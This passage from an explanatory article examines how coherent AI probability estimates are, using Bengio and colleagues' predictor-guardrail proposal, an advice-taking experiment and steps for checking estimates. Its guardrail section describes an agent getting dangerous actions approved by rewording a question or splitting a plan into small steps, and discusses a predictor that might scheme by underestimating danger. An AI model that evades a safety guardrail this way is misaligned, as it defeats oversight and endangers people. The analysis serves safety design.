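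Another AI could then propose actions, with the predictor as a guardrail. The system would block any action predicted to raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with doing nothing.

Suppose an AI agent running a chemical plant proposes raising the pressure. The chance of an accident is 0.1% if it does nothing. Raising the pressure leaves the chance at 0.1% if the relief valve works but increases it to 4.1% if the valve is stuck, which has a 10% chance. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4.1% = 0.5%, which is 1.6 higher in log-odds than doing nothing. A guardrail that limits this increase to 1 should block the action. But if the predictor assumes the valve works because it probably does, it will output 0.1% and the guardrail will allow the action.

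In this design, the network can give a probability directly, or a second component can propose relevant unknown facts, such as the state of the valve, and average over them. If the two answers differ, the decision depends on which method the system happens to use. An agent could also get its actions approved by searching for a way to split the question that makes them seem safe.

Bengio and colleagues expect the direct answers to be less coherent, and the averaging is partly meant to fix this. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the single set of probabilities that follows from the starting assumptions and the data. The posterior obeys the rules of probability, so a perfectly trained predictor would give the same answer directly or by averaging. A predictor that answered 50% to everything would not score well in training, because its answers would be far from the posterior.

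Current language models don't have this training. Even the most coherent one that Potash tested had an average gap of 1.5 percentage points on questions that left out rare events. For the chemical plant, an error of 0.4 percentage points is enough to get the wrong action approved.

Coherence wouldn't solve every problem with splitting. An agent could divide a dangerous plan into ten actions, each of which raises the log-odds of harm by 0.5. A guardrail that compared each action only with stopping at that point would approve all ten, and the chance of harm would rise from 0.1% to about 13%. A coherent predictor would give the right answer, but only if the system queried it about the whole plan. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor were perfect.

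They also answer several objections to the design. One is that a capable predictor might develop goals anyway, and might give false answers to pursue them. They reply that nothing in training would reward a predictor for the effects of its answers, so training would have no reason to favour a scheming one. To cause serious harm, it would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, or by a very large amount. They express this as a limit:

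chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C

R is the largest share of predictors that would be dangerous at any one level of training error if predictors were picked at random before training. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The inequality is a theorem, but the arguments that R and C are small are informal.

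Another objection is that a network might hold information that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system would have to state the facts behind an averaged answer, and that training would penalise inconsistent probabilities. They concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may hold information that it can't put into words.

A third objection is that nobody can calculate the exact posterior for realistic questions. One proposed response is to leave a safety margin and refuse to answer when the uncertainty is too great. For example, if a predictor's log-odds could be wrong by 0.3, a guardrail with a limit of 1 would approve only increases below 0.7. The margin works only if someone can say how large the errors might be.

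The argument doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The proposal is also still theoretical, with no finished method for sorting the training data into facts and claims. Its requirement for coherence is sound, but a coherent predictor could still badly underestimate a risk that rarely appears in its data.

### How people combine advice with their own judgment

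Uncertainty propagates through one more step when a person reads a model's estimate and combines it with what they already think.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this step with 377 US residents. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) In each of 160 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a face and gave the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then said either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. More accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of a bonus.

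On average, participants moved 7 percentage points towards the advice. They moved furthest when it contradicted a confident answer, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. After the advice "More likely Over 21", participants who had already given a probability above about 62% typically left it unchanged. The pattern was the same whether or not participants had been told how accurate the assistant was.

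This looks more like complying with the advice than weighing it as evidence. The results fit a rule in which people move part of the way to the nearest probability that agrees with the advice. Someone who starts at 20% and hears "over 21" moves towards 50%, while someone who starts at 70% already agrees and stays there. With one adjustable number, this rule predicted the average answers better than a distorted version of Bayes' rule with three.

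When a person and an assistant agree, confidence should usually rise. If a person is 80% sure and an assistant that is right 80% of the time agrees, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or 94%, provided their errors are independent. If both relied on the same misleading clue, their agreement adds little and confidence should stay near 80%.

Correlation neglect also seems to affect people who receive a model's estimates. Kovach and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which radiologists judged X-rays with help from an AI. The radiologists combined the AI's advice with their own opinion as if the two were unrelated, although both came from the same image. They also gave the AI's advice too little weight compared with their own opinion.

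The assistant in the photograph experiment gave no probabilities or ranges, so the results don't show whether people notice when a model's numbers contradict one another or its intervals are too narrow. In ordinary use, people may never see a contradiction, because someone who asks only for the total cost of a kitchen doesn't see that the model's estimates for the parts would add up to a different total. An experiment could show one group only the total and another group both the total and estimates for the parts that don't add up to it, then compare how much each group relies on the total.

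### When an incoherent adviser still helps

An incoherent model is still useful if it improves on what the person would have done without it. The experiments on diversification and interval estimates show how badly unaided people can do.

An adviser can improve a person's estimate even when the adviser is less accurate than the person. Suppose a homeowner's estimates of the total are typically wrong by $10,000 and a model's by $15,000. If their errors are independent, the best weighted average has a typical error of about $8,300. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both rely on the same out-of-date prices, the typical error of the best average rises to about $9,800. At a correlation of two-thirds or more, the best weight on the model's estimate is zero or negative.

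Renda and colleagues asked o4-mini to estimate salaries, and its estimates were nearly always less accurate than the average of 30 job advertisements. Yet combining the two gave a more accurate figure than the advertisements alone 70% of the time. On health questions, combining the model's estimate with data on five patients beat the data alone 70% of the time, but with 30 patients it did so only half the time. A model's estimate therefore tends to help most when little other data is available, though for salaries and company finance it remained useful with more data. The study compared the model with calculations from small samples, not with people working unaided, and the model is now well out of date.

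There is a strong case for using a model's imperfect estimates in a kitchen budget, where the alternative is one person's guess and contractors' quotes will soon correct the worst mistakes. The case is much weaker for a guardrail, because the probabilities are tiny, the system acts without human review, and an agent may be searching for the wording that produces the lowest estimate.

### Checking an estimate

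Someone who has to act on a model's estimate can check it in a few steps, most of which need only a few more questions:

1. **Find the number that would change the decision.** For the household, it is a 10% chance of exceeding $55,000. If no plausible correction could cross that line, the estimate is good enough.
2. **Ask by another route, in a new conversation.** Get estimates for the parts and add them up, or ask for the probability of each state of an unknown fact and combine the answers. In Potash's tests, a gap of more than 0.5 in log-odds was a warning sign. That is about 12 percentage points near 50%, or a factor of about 1.6 for a small probability. If the answers disagree, look for a missing item before averaging them.
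3. **Ask what could make several things go wrong together.** Recalculate with correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the model says it ran a simulation, ask for the code and run it.
4. **Widen the ranges.** Past cases with known outcomes are the best guide to how much. Without them, try making each range a quarter wider and then twice as wide, since the best-performing models' intervals on news questions were between half and four-fifths of the width they needed.
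5. **Replace the most uncertain input with real information.** An electrician's fixed quote for the wiring is worth more than another ten estimates from the model.
6. **If the decision still changes from one version to another, plan for both answers.** The household could take the loan, sign a fixed-price contract, or leave the flooring until the other bills are in.
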